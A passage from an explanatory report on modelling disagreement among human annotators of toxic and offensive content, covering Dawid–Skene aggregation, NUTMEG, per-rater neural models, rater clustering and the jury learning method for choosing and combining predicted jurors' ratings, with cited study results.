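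The gain depends on how bad the raters are. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial. With five ratings per product, Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the correct categories, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. When mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones, the advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

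The method can also save money. Passonneau and Carpenter paid 228 crowdworkers to choose the dictionary senses of 45 words, each in about 1,000 sentences, and collected up to 25 ratings per sentence. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with an estimated $0.70 using trained students. For 42 of the 45 words, at least 80% of the inferred labels had a probability above 99%, even though the trained students had agreed poorly on many of the words. But those probabilities depend on the independence assumption, and in the invented example a three-to-two split also produced 99.9%.

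Trusted labels can prevent EM from converging on wrong estimates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well AI models recognise sights and sounds in videos, fixed the labels of a gold subset and used them to estimate each rater's initial error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels in a similar way to combine two AI classifiers. With only two raters, you cannot tell from a disagreement alone which one is wrong. Trusted labels add knowledge when the question is factual, but on matters of opinion they add the views of whoever wrote them.

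### When a minority looks incompetent

Suppose S and T recognise coded insults that P, Q and R miss, or hold a stricter standard. Either way, their estimated accuracy is 6 in 10, the same as for a rater who mislabelled four random comments by mistake. A developer who used this score to screen workers might stop hiring S and T.

The ratings suggest that S and T are not careless. If two people each made four random mistakes in ten comments, the chance that they would get the same four wrong is 1 in 210. But the model assumes independent errors, so it can only represent a shared opinion as a coincidence. P, Q and R's votes are not independent either, and counting them as three separate pieces of evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is.

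Expert judgements can also show patterns that a model with one true answer and independent errors would not capture. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, asked ten anaesthetists to judge from data on 200 patients whether each was fit for elective surgery. The researchers found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other.

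Dawid–Skene also has trouble with rating scales, because it treats each point as its own category. *AGORA* (2026), a study of combining ratings from AI judges, shows that this is the wrong model if quality varies continuously, and that a plain mean can then be more accurate, even with many items.

*ARTICLE* (2024) instead judges raters by their consistency with themselves, which is meant to protect minority views. S and T would pass this test if they applied their standard consistently, but so would a rater who repeats the same mistake.

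### Item difficulty and pooled estimates

Some later models penalize raters more fairly but still assume that each item has a single correct answer. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) estimates the difficulty of each image along with its label and each rater's expertise. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) also allows for guessing and for some items separating good raters from bad ones more sharply than others. Such a model could treat comments 7 to 10 as hard, which would reduce the penalty for S and T, but it would still count either their answer or the majority's as wrong.

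Partial pooling, which treats all raters' parameters as draws from a common distribution, helps when a rater has judged few items. A rater with three ratings gets an estimate close to the population average, while one with 300 gets an estimate based mostly on their own ratings. Paun and colleagues found that this usually improved predictions of new ratings. But on the language game, the partially pooled model matched 89% of gold labels, against 94% for the unpooled model. They attribute this to the players falling into two groups, a few very good players and many weak ones. A single average describes neither group, and the same problem could arise when two groups of raters hold different opinions.

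### NUTMEG: a separate answer for each group

Other models allow more than one correct answer. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) explains that cultural consensus theory assumes people whose answers are closest to the group's know more, but that newer versions allow several groups to each have their own consensus. A model can still discard minority answers when it chooses a final one. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) estimates an answer for each cluster of raters but keeps only the largest cluster's answer in its experiments.

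*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of raters, such as women or people over 60, has its own true label for each item. A rater gives their group's label with a probability that represents their competence, and otherwise answers according to a personal habit, such as always clicking "not toxic". If S and T belonged to a different recorded group from P, Q and R, NUTMEG could treat all five as competent and report two answers for each contested comment.

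Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the true opinions. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five ratings each. They varied both the share of items on which the groups disagreed and the amount of random answering, which they call spam. As disagreement increased, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions. NUTMEG recovered most of them without losing accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the single-answer model it most resembles.

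NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, and underestimated it when they disagreed about almost everything. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% reduced its accuracy for the minority by an average of 4.22%. The simulation also matches NUTMEG's assumptions, since all raters in a group share one opinion and the model is given each rater's group.

A second simulation varied the size of the smaller group, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items. The table shows how often NUTMEG recovered that group's opinion.

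| Ratings per item | Group is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Because the groups agreed on 80% of items, copying the majority's true opinion would have been right for the minority 80% of the time. NUTMEG was right less often than that when the minority made up 10% of raters and each item had five ratings. In that setting, about 59% of items would have no minority rater, so the model has to infer the minority's opinion on them from other items. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough raters from each group instead of only collecting more ratings overall.

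The NUTMEG paper tested its method on real ratings by training text classifiers on the raw ratings or on labels from NUTMEG, majority vote or MACE. It then compared the classifiers' predictions with the ratings of new people in each demographic group. On politeness, the NUTMEG classifiers were significantly better when the groups were based on age, education or gender, but not race. On offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another.

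Ivey and colleagues found that many of the offensive-language items divided people for reasons that demographics did not capture. Whether someone objects to "You're a f—ing legend" depends on what they think of swearing. If people within the same recorded group disagree about swearing, NUTMEG can mistake a sincere dissenter for a spammer, just as Dawid–Skene does. Gender and politics may often be poor ways to group raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* found no significant difference between men and women, or between conservatives, moderates and liberals, in how closely raters matched the aggregated labels, although groups with the same average could still differ on individual items. Developers could instead group raters by how they answer, which NUTMEG allows but Ivey and colleagues did not test.

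## Models that predict each rater's judgement

Dawid–Skene and NUTMEG estimate labels for items that people have already rated. A moderation team also needs judgements of new comments that nobody has rated. Rater models use each person's past ratings to predict these judgements.

Most rater models begin the same way. A language model called an encoder turns the text of item i into a list of numbers, hᵢ, that represents its content. In the general form that Xu and Jurgens give, a function φ(hᵢ, eⱼ) then combines the text with eⱼ, a representation of rater j, to predict the rating. Training adjusts the model to reduce

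Σ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, ŷᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the rating that rater j gave item i, ŷᵢⱼ is the prediction, and ℓ measures the error. The sum covers only ratings that exist, so the empty cells in the table of ratings don't matter. For labels, ℓ is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the label the rater chose. For scores it is usually the squared error.

Some choices of φ let a model represent only a rater's general tendency, such as strictness (ρ in the notation of Chew and colleagues). Others also let it represent how that rater reads a particular item (δ), which takes more data to learn.

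### A separate output head for each rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compares three designs based on BERT, an encoder that represents each text as 768 numbers. The first trains a separate copy of BERT for every rater, so the computation needed grows quickly with the number of raters. The second uses one copy with a single extra layer, which has one yes-or-no output per rater. The third, called multi-task, also uses one copy but gives each rater a small classifier, called a head. Each head learns only from its own rater's labels, while the shared encoder learns from everyone's.

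The loss for an item is the sum of the errors of the heads whose raters labelled it. One of the datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 social media posts and 18 raters. About three people labelled each post, so a typical post trains only three of the 18 heads.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that taking a majority vote before training can make labels inconsistent. For example, the same phrase may appear in two comments. If most of the first comment's raters find the phrase offensive and most of the second comment's raters do not, the two majority labels will conflict even though every rater was consistent. A model with a separate head for each rater avoids this problem because each head learns from one person's labels.

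They tested the designs on hate speech and on six emotions in Reddit posts. On all seven tasks, predicting every rater's label and then taking the majority did at least as well as training on majority labels. Differences between the heads' predictions also tracked disagreement among raters more closely than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. However, the accuracy test compared the heads' combined vote with the majority label, so it did not measure how well each head predicted its own rater.

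The raters also labelled unusually large numbers of posts, averaging about 4,800 each for the Gab data and about 2,400 each for the emotion data. A head for a yes-or-no question has 1,538 parameters (768 weights and a constant for each of the two answers). Thousands of labels may be enough to fit them, but a crowdworker who has rated 20 comments has provided far too few.

### Learned rater embeddings

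Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, designed a model called AART for raters with few labels. It gives each rater an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts. The embedding is as long as the representation of the text, and the model adds the two together:

g(xᵢ, aⱼ) = e(xᵢ) + f(aⱼ)

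Here e(xᵢ) represents the text and f(aⱼ) represents the rater. A single classification layer, shared by all raters, turns the sum into a label. The loss has three parts:

L = L_CE + λ Σ ‖f(aⱼ)‖ + α Σ L_C(j, j′)

The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy for individual ratings. The second penalises large embeddings. The third is a contrastive loss, which moves the embeddings of two raters who labelled the same text closer together if they chose the same label and further apart if they did not. The constants λ and α weight the second and third parts.

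The penalty has the most effect on raters with few labels. When a rater has given only three ratings, their embedding stays small, so the model's prediction for them stays close to a prediction from the text alone, much as with partial pooling. The contrastive loss also lets the model learn about a new rater from their agreement with raters who have more labels.

The table shows F1 scores for predicting individual raters' labels, averaged over ten runs.

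| Dataset | Majority-label model | Separate heads | AART without contrastive loss | AART with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Irony in posts and replies | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.6 | 71.1 |

On one measure, separate heads did worse than a model that gave the same prediction for every rater. They beat that model on a second measure, global-level F1, by 74.2 to 72.0 on the offensive tweets, probably because this measure gives more weight to prolific raters, whose heads had enough data. AART gained about 3 points on offensive and toxic tweets. Its 1-point gain on irony is smaller than the variation between runs.

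AART's simplicity also limits what it can learn. Mokhberian and colleagues describe one fully connected classification layer. If that layer is linear, with weights W, then W(e(xᵢ) + f(aⱼ)) equals We(xᵢ) + Wf(aⱼ), and the second term does not depend on the text. A rater's embedding would therefore shift the log-odds of "offensive" by the same amount for every item. It could represent someone who is stricter than average, but not someone who tolerates swearing and objects to sexism. A separate head for each rater can represent the latter because it has its own weights for the text, but it needs many more labels.

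### The jury learning network

Gordon and colleagues wanted a model that could learn such specific reactions from ordinary crowdsourced data. In their toxicity dataset, raters judged about 31 comments each on average, and most judged only 20. The researchers adapted a network from recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film. Unlike a film, which usually has ratings from other users, a new comment has none, so the network must rely on the comment's text.

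The network combines three kinds of input:

1. **Text.** BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a content embedding.
2. **Rater.** Each rater has their own embedding.
3. **Groups.** Further embeddings represent the rater's gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, whether they are a parent, and whether religion is important in their life.

A group embedding is trained on the ratings of all the group's members, which helps when one person has rated few items. The rater embedding can then capture how that person differs from their groups.

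The network joins these embeddings into one long list, x₀, and passes it to a Deep and Cross Network. The "cross" part consists of layers that each calculate

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wxₗ + b) + xₗ

where xₗ is the output of the previous layer, W and b are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Because W mixes the entries first, the multiplication can combine a number about the text with a number about the rater. Suppose one number is high for comments that contain swearing and another is high for people who dislike it. Their product is large only when both are high, so the model can predict that a particular person will object to a particular comment. AART's addition cannot do this. The "deep" part is a stack of ordinary neural network layers that can find less regular combinations. The network ends with a single predicted rating on the scale from 0 to 4.

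Gordon and colleagues first tuned BERTweet on the Jigsaw comments. They then trained the whole network on the 107,620 comments for two passes, with squared error as the loss. Language models of this kind soon start to memorise their training examples, so the researchers then froze BERTweet and trained the rest of the network for eight more passes.

### Errors for individual raters

The test used 5,000 comments that were not in the training data, with 24,545 ratings from 11,262 people. Gordon and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted rating and the real one. A version of BERTweet that makes one prediction per comment had an error of 0.90. The jury learning network had an error of 0.81 when given only each rater's groups, and 0.61 when also given the rater's identity. Group information therefore reduced the error by 0.09, and identity by a further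 0.20.

| Raters | Number | One prediction per comment | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The single prediction was least accurate for Black raters, with an error 35% larger than for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced that gap to about 5% and improved predictions for all four groups.

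For comparison, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that always guessing the average rating gives an error of about 1.05 on the same dataset. The test samples differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that giving a model the comment lowers the error by about 0.15 and adding information about the rater lowers it by about another 0.29.

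The error of 0.61 was measured on new comments, but for raters whose other ratings the network had already learned from. For a new rater, the network would have no trained embedding and would have to rely on group information, so its error would probably be closer to 0.81 or higher.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each rater is. This takes only one number per person, called an offset, which is the average difference between the rater's past ratings and a shared model's predictions. Adding the offset to the shared model's prediction for a new comment gives a prediction of that rater's rating.

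Suppose a shared model predicts the mean ratings in the invented table at the start of this report: 3.6, 1.0 and 1.8. Rater A gave those comments 3, 0 and 0, about 1.1 below the predictions on average. Rater E gave all three a 4, about 1.9 above. If the shared model predicts 1.5 for a fourth comment, adding these average differences as offsets gives personal predictions of 0.4 for Rater A and 3.4 for Rater E. Each rater's offset is the same for every comment, so it doesn't show which comments that rater minds.

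*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) introduced the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. It reports that personal tuning could improve the accuracy of existing toxicity classifiers, such as Jigsaw's Perspective API, by 86% on average. Gordon and colleagues describe this tuning as a simple positive or negative offset for each rater. The 86% is not comparable with the fall from 0.90 to 0.61, because the measures and starting classifiers differ. Gordon and colleagues do not report the error of an offset-only model on their own test, so it is unknown how much of their gain comes from adjusting for each rater's strictness.

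If a rater's scores differ from the shared model's predictions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 20 such differences has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so 20 ratings are enough for a fair estimate of how strict the rater is. They provide much less information about how the rater reacts to jokes about religion, because few or none of the 20 comments may contain one.

Results from a model that doesn't use the text also give some idea of how much raters' habits matter. Xu and colleagues tested probabilistic matrix factorisation, which uses only the identities of raters and items. Because the test items were new, its predictions depended on little except each rater's habits. It generally had the largest errors of all the systems they tested, but it was better at predicting ratings of doctors' communication with patients than a fine-tuned Llama model that was given both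 the text and the raters' demographics.

A strict rater can hold a real and stable opinion, and a model should reproduce it. But a rater's offset also captures differences in how people use a scale. Two readers may find a comment equally bad, but one rates it 2 and the other rates it 3. Careless raters can be the easiest to predict. If Rater E clicks 4 every time without reading, a model that learns this will have zero error for Rater E.

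One way to test whether a personal model has learned more than a rater's strictness is to compare how accurately it and a shared model rank the comments that rater judged. An offset for strictness shifts all predictions for the rater equally, so it can't change their order. If the personal model ranks the comments more accurately, it has learned something about what the rater objects to.

### Whether demographics help once the rater is known

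Gordon and colleagues tested a model given raters' group information but not their identities. They did not test one given only identities, so their results cannot show whether a rater's race or age still improves predictions once the model has that person's own ratings.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added layers for demographic groups to models that already predicted individual raters' judgements of toxic content. They found no significant improvement. They attribute this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

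A larger study followed. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. Together these had 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings from four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
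- the text and a number that identifies the rater
- the text, the demographics and the number.

They trained each version 30 times on each dataset. When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographics gave a small, consistent improvement over the text alone. The identifying number gave a much larger improvement, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, no version noticeably outperformed the one that used only the text.

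These results seem to conflict, because if the model had learned how demographics relate to ratings, the demographics should have improved its predictions for new people too. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using rare combinations of attributes to identify individual raters. In the offensiveness data, for instance, 17 raters were white women aged 50 to 59 with a college degree, but only one was a white non-binary person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so those attributes were enough to identify that rater.

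To check, they compared people whose combination of attributes was unique with people who had the most common combinations. Demographics improved predictions most for people with unique combinations and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the others. Another explanation the researchers mention is that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more, but that would not explain why demographics failed to help with new raters.

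The same problem may affect jury learning's 0.81. According to Xu and colleagues, the toxicity data has about 17,000 raters and about 2,500 combinations of demographic attributes. That is an average of about seven raters per combination, and some must have fewer. The group-only network may therefore have partly learned individual raters' judgements, in which case 0.81 would be too optimistic for raters who were not in the training data.

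Orlikowski and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographics improved predictions but rater identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. The 2025 study covered only US raters and four attributes, so it leaves open whether politics or personal experience of harassment would be more useful. A stronger language model might make better predictions from the same profiles, but no model can recover differences between raters that the profiles do not reflect.

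Demographics can be useful even if they don't make each prediction more accurate. For example, a developer who wants a jury with a certain mix of people needs to know which groups the raters belong to.

### Demographic experts and synthetic ratings

Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier models failed to benefit from demographics partly because they used the same network for every rater. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks with a gate that selects which ones to use. The gate receives embeddings of the text, the rater and the rater's demographics, joined into a vector x. It computes a weight for each expert, p = softmax(Wx + b), and keeps the two or three experts with the largest weights. A final layer turns the weighted sum of their outputs into a predicted rating.

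Extra terms in the loss keep the gate from relying on only a few experts and push it to use different experts for different groups. Xu and colleagues found that the experts specialised by demographic group on several datasets. This is weak evidence that the groups judge differently, because the loss rewards this specialisation.

They compared DEM-MoE with five other systems, including their own version of jury learning, and calculated errors within each demographic category.

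| Dataset | Items | Raters | Rater overlap between training and test | How DEM-MoE did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 | 17,172 | 40% | Lowest error in every category |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 92% | Lowest except for race |
| Doctors' communication | 2,230 | 589 | 87% | Lowest except for gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 91% | Tied for lowest on gender and education |
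| Chatbot safety | 350 | 123 | 85% | Worse than a fine-tuned Llama model |

DEM-MoE did best where raters disagreed a lot and did poorly on safety, where demographics predicted ratings least. However, the comparison didn't include a version of DEM-MoE without demographic inputs, so it doesn't show whether demographics or some other part of the design produced the gains. Xu and colleagues rule out model size because some larger models did worse. But DEM-MoE had 2.47 million trainable parameters and their version of jury learning had 0.49 million, so size could still explain part of the difference between those two.

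Jury learning was often among the second-best systems, but it did much worse on toxicity, the dataset that Gordon and colleagues had used to develop it. One possible reason is that few raters appeared in both the training and test data. Xu and colleagues gave all unfamiliar raters the same untrained embedding, which removes the information that had reduced the error from 0.81 to 0.61. They also used a different text encoder. DEM-MoE was tested on the same unfamiliar raters and did better, so low overlap cannot be the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each comment before scoring them, DEM-MoE's advantage on toxicity largely disappeared.

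Some demographic groups had few ratings, so Xu and colleagues also tried adding synthetic ones. They prompted language models to rate items as a person with a given profile would. The best of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, had a lower error than always guessing the average rating on three datasets, but a higher error on politeness (0.93 against 0.85) and doctors' communication (1.02 against 0.87).

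Xu and colleagues then trained DEM-MoE on mixtures of human and synthetic ratings, and no mixture helped on every dataset. Predictions improved most for offensiveness and safety, hardly changed for politeness, and did not improve for doctors' communication. Synthetic ratings from randomly chosen profiles generally helped more than ratings from profiles chosen to add a range of views. This suggests the benefit came from more training data rather than from recovering missing opinions. They advise against substituting synthetic ratings for human ones.

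### Grouping raters by how they answer

Many datasets contain no demographic information. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead group raters by how often they agree. Their method has four steps:

1. For each pair of raters, calculate kappa on the items that both have labelled.
2. Treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between the two raters, and use a standard clustering algorithm to put nearby raters together.
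3. Give each item one label per cluster, by majority vote among the cluster's members.
4. Train a model to predict each cluster's label, using any of the three designs that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used for individuals.

This gives each output more data to learn from. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, one of the 11 raters labelled 7,982 tweets and another only 676. A model trained only on the second rater's labels would have few examples to learn from.

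Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. They could compare clusters with individuals on only 15 of these, because in the rest the same few people had labelled every item, so there was nothing to cluster. The table gives macro-F1 for five of the 15, using the best of the three designs for each. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

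| Dataset | Raters | Majority-label model | Individual raters | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin, sentiment | 11 | 23.5 | 50.0 | 71.8 |
| Mozambican Portuguese, sentiment | 6 | 26.5 | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| English, emotion | 82 | 46.0 | 55.5 | 60.4 |
| English, hate speech | 18 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo, hate speech | 6 | 83.7 | 88.2 | 87.6 |

Clusters beat individual raters on 13 of the 15 datasets, although some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

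The large gains over the majority-label model are less impressive than they look, because that model seems to have learned almost nothing on three of the datasets. About 66% of the Mozambican Portuguese tweets are neutral, so labelling every tweet neutral would give a macro-F1 of about 26.5, the same as the majority-label model's score. Its scores for Nigerian Pidgin and for English hate speech are also close to what always choosing the most common label would give. A better training procedure might have fixed this.

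The number of clusters is also somewhat arbitrary. Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of ratings for any item, which was usually three. That number depends on how many people the dataset's creators hired per item, not on how many points of view the raters hold.

To score the models, Belay and colleagues took a majority vote across the clusters' predictions and compared it with the majority label of the original raters. This shows that clustering can help to predict the majority label, but it does not test how well each cluster's predictions match its own members' labels. In a large pool of raters divided like P, Q and R against S and T in the earlier example, clustering could group the people who share S and T's view and learn to predict their labels accurately. But if the other two clusters held the majority's view, they would outvote this one on every contested comment,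 and the result would be scored as correct.

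## Choosing a jury and combining its predicted votes

A rater model can produce thousands of predictions for one comment, one for each person in its training data. A moderation team needs a single decision, so it has to choose whose predictions count and how to combine them. In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, the developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and only the predictions for its members count.

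### From seats to a verdict

The procedure has six steps:

1. **State the seats.** The developer describes who may fill each seat. There are 12 seats by default, as in American courts. A description can be broad, such as "Black", or narrow, such as "Black LGBTQ+ woman", and a seat can also go to a particular rater.
2. **Draw the jurors.** The program randomly picks people from the dataset who fit the descriptions.
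3. **Predict their ratings.** The jury learning network predicts how each juror would rate the comment.
4. **Average the ratings.** If the task uses labels instead of scores, the program takes a majority vote.
5. **Repeat.** The program draws 100 juries with the same make-up and calculates an average for each.
6. **Take the median.** The median of the 100 averages is the verdict.

Suppose a developer gives nine seats to group A and three to group B. For one comment, the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 among members of A and 1.8 among members of B, on the scale from 0 to 4. A typical jury's average is then (9 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.8) / 12, or 0.9. If only scores above 1 count as toxic, the comment stays up.

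When both groups are large, the median of the 100 juries will be close to this figure, so each group's share of the seats acts as a weight on its average prediction. The verdict is still a pseudo-human judgement, since the view that 0.9 represents may be held by nobody in either group. But the developer has chosen the weights and can publish them, whereas the weights in an ordinary average depend on who signed up to rate.

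### Why the program draws a hundred juries

Taking the median of many averages (median-of-means) limits the effect of a few bad predictions. Suppose 200 people are eligible for 12 identical seats. The model correctly predicts a rating of 0.8 for 199 of them but wrongly predicts 4 for the other. Any jury that includes this person averages 1.07 and calls the comment toxic, but the person sits on only about six of the 100 juries, so the median stays at 0.8.

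The median can't correct an error that affects most jurors. If the model's predictions are all 0.3 points too low, every jury's average and the verdict are also 0.3 points too low. Gordon and colleagues describe one way such an error could arise for a small group. The model learns about each rater partly from similar raters, so if it has little data on a group, it may rely too heavily on other raters' data and make its predictions for the group's members too similar to those for everyone else.

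Small groups also weaken the protection against single errors. If four seats go to a group with only five raters, each of them sits on 80% of the juries, so one bad prediction affects most of the averages. The interface blocks groups with too few raters to fill the draws and prompts the developer to collect more data. But a group that passes this check can still be small. If ten people share four seats and the 9,087 White raters in the test data share the other eight, each of the ten has as much influence on the verdict as about 450 White raters. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, advise using predictions for small groups to find items that need more real ratings from those groups, not to replace recruiting raters from them.

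The program also reports how many of the 100 juries reached each decision, for example 85 "toxic" and 15 "not toxic". In the example with groups A and B, suppose predicted ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8. The averages of 12-person juries then have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so about a third of the juries will average above 1 even though the verdict is 0.9. The developer can see from this split that the decision depends heavily on which members of the two groups are drawn.

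The share of dissenting juries depends on jury size as well as on how many people disagree, so it should not be read as the share of people who disagree. If 60% of a large pool would call a comment toxic, about 75% of randomly drawn 11-person juries would do so by majority vote, and about 98% of 101-person juries would. A larger jury therefore makes the verdict look more settled even when opinions in the pool stay the same. The share of dissenting juries is also not the probability that the verdict is wrong, because an error common to all the predictions would leave the juries in agreement. To see how many people object, the developer needs the individual predictions. The interface also shows these, and places each juror within the range of predictions for their group to discourage developers from treating one member as typical of the rest.

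### Juries that vary with the item

A fixed jury may suit some comments better than others, so Gordon and colleagues allow conditional juries, whose make-up depends on the item. In their sample code, six seats stay the same for every tweet. The other six go to women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black raters if it contains "#blm". A developer could also base the jury's make-up on the output of software that sorts comments by topic.

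A hashtag rule would miss a coded insult like the one in comment 2 of the invented table. Fleisig and colleagues add that a developer may not recognise which group a comment targets, and may choose jurors who confirm the developer's own view. They trained one model to identify the targeted groups and another to predict how members of those groups would rate the comment. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the first model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial groups. The error in predicting the average rating of raters in a predicted target group was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model with no information about raters.

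With automatic selection, developers no longer choose a jury for each comment, but someone still has to decide that the targeted groups should judge. Automatic selection also works poorly when a comment sets two groups against each other, for instance by accusing one of harming the other. Fleisig and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Filling seats this way requires sensitive information, such as which raters are gay when the comment is about gay people. Raters' survey and demographic answers can also identify them. In the toxicity data, Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of these answers belonged to more than one rater. Gordon and colleagues' interface shows each juror's background and past ratings, and they suggest making a version of it public so that outsiders can try different juries. This would make the system more open but reduce the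 jurors' privacy.

Asking fewer questions may reduce the risk. Fleisig and colleagues predicted ratings about as well from three answers (race, use of social media, and whether toxic posts are a problem) as from a full set of demographic questions, with an error of 0.79 in both cases. But a developer who never asks about sexuality can't reserve jury seats by sexuality. Removing the link between raters and their ratings can also prevent a developer from modelling individual raters. *Venire* (2024), which describes a system to help community moderators review content in panels, notes that such models generally need rater identifiers, though they don't need several ratings per item.

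### Counterfactual juries

A developer, or someone whose comment the team removed, might ask how different the jury would have had to be to reach the opposite verdict. Gordon and colleagues call the answer a counterfactual jury. If pₖ is the number of seats that group k has now and p*ₖ is the number it would have on the new jury, the program minimises

Σ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

The new jury must have the same number of seats as the original, no group can have a negative number of seats, and the new average must fall on the other side of the threshold. The table applies these conditions to the earlier example, where moving one seat from A to B raises the average by 0.1.

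| Seats for group A | Seats for group B | Average | Above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.9 | No |
| 8 | 4 | 1.0 | No |
| 7 | 5 | 1.1 | Yes |

Two seats must move to group B for a toxic verdict, because moving one brings the average to exactly 1.0, which does not pass. In their study of moderators, Gordon and colleagues counted a score of 1 or more as toxic, so one seat would be enough under that rule. If group B's prediction had been 0.9 instead of 1.8, no division of the seats would have produced a toxic verdict for this comment.

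With more than two groups, squaring the changes favours spreading them out. Taking two seats from A and giving both to B gives a sum of 2² + 2², or 8. Taking one seat from A and one from a third group, and giving both to B, gives 1² + 1² + 2², or 6. The program may therefore return a jury that takes seats from several groups when taking them from one would have been easier to explain.

A developer can use the same calculation to find which seats to change to get a preferred verdict. Gordon and colleagues accept that jury learning does not prevent this, and that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They argue that ordinary training also favours some people's views, but without anyone having to say whose. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can contest it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes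 potential jurors for an impermissible reason. However, outsiders who object cannot change a jury unless the organisation gives them that power. Developers could limit their own discretion by agreeing on the jury with the people affected before seeing its verdicts on live comments.

### Predicting the verdict of a known panel

Gordon and colleagues tested whole juries using comments with ten raters, because no comment in the toxicity data had 12. They treated each set of ten raters as a jury. Across 550 of these juries, they compared the mean of the real ratings with the mean of the model's predictions for the same ten people. The model's average error was 0.27. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, had an error of 0.41.

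The comparison favours jury learning because its model had the identities of the panel's members and the standard classifier did not. If people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1.2, the mean of ten randomly chosen ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Even a classifier that predicted the population's average perfectly would then miss the panel's mean by about 0.3 on average, so much of the 0.41 could come from sampling variation. Fleisig and colleagues got a similar improvement on panels of about five raters, from 0.49 to 0.41, and call it "unsurprising" for the same reason. The test shows that the model can reproduce the average rating of known people, which is what a jury requires, but not that jury learning estimates public opinion better than a standard classifier does.

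The model's average error for one person was 0.61, and averaging over a panel of ten would have reduced this to about 0.2 if the errors had been independent. The actual error for panels was 0.27, which suggests that the model's predictions are sometimes too high or too low for most of the people who rate a comment, although the comments with ten ratings may just have been harder to predict.

Every juror is someone in the dataset, so the model always has some of that person's own ratings to learn from. Xu and colleagues got poor toxicity results from their version of the network, but their test included many unfamiliar raters, so those results are less worrying for juries than for predictions about new people.

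### The juries that moderators chose

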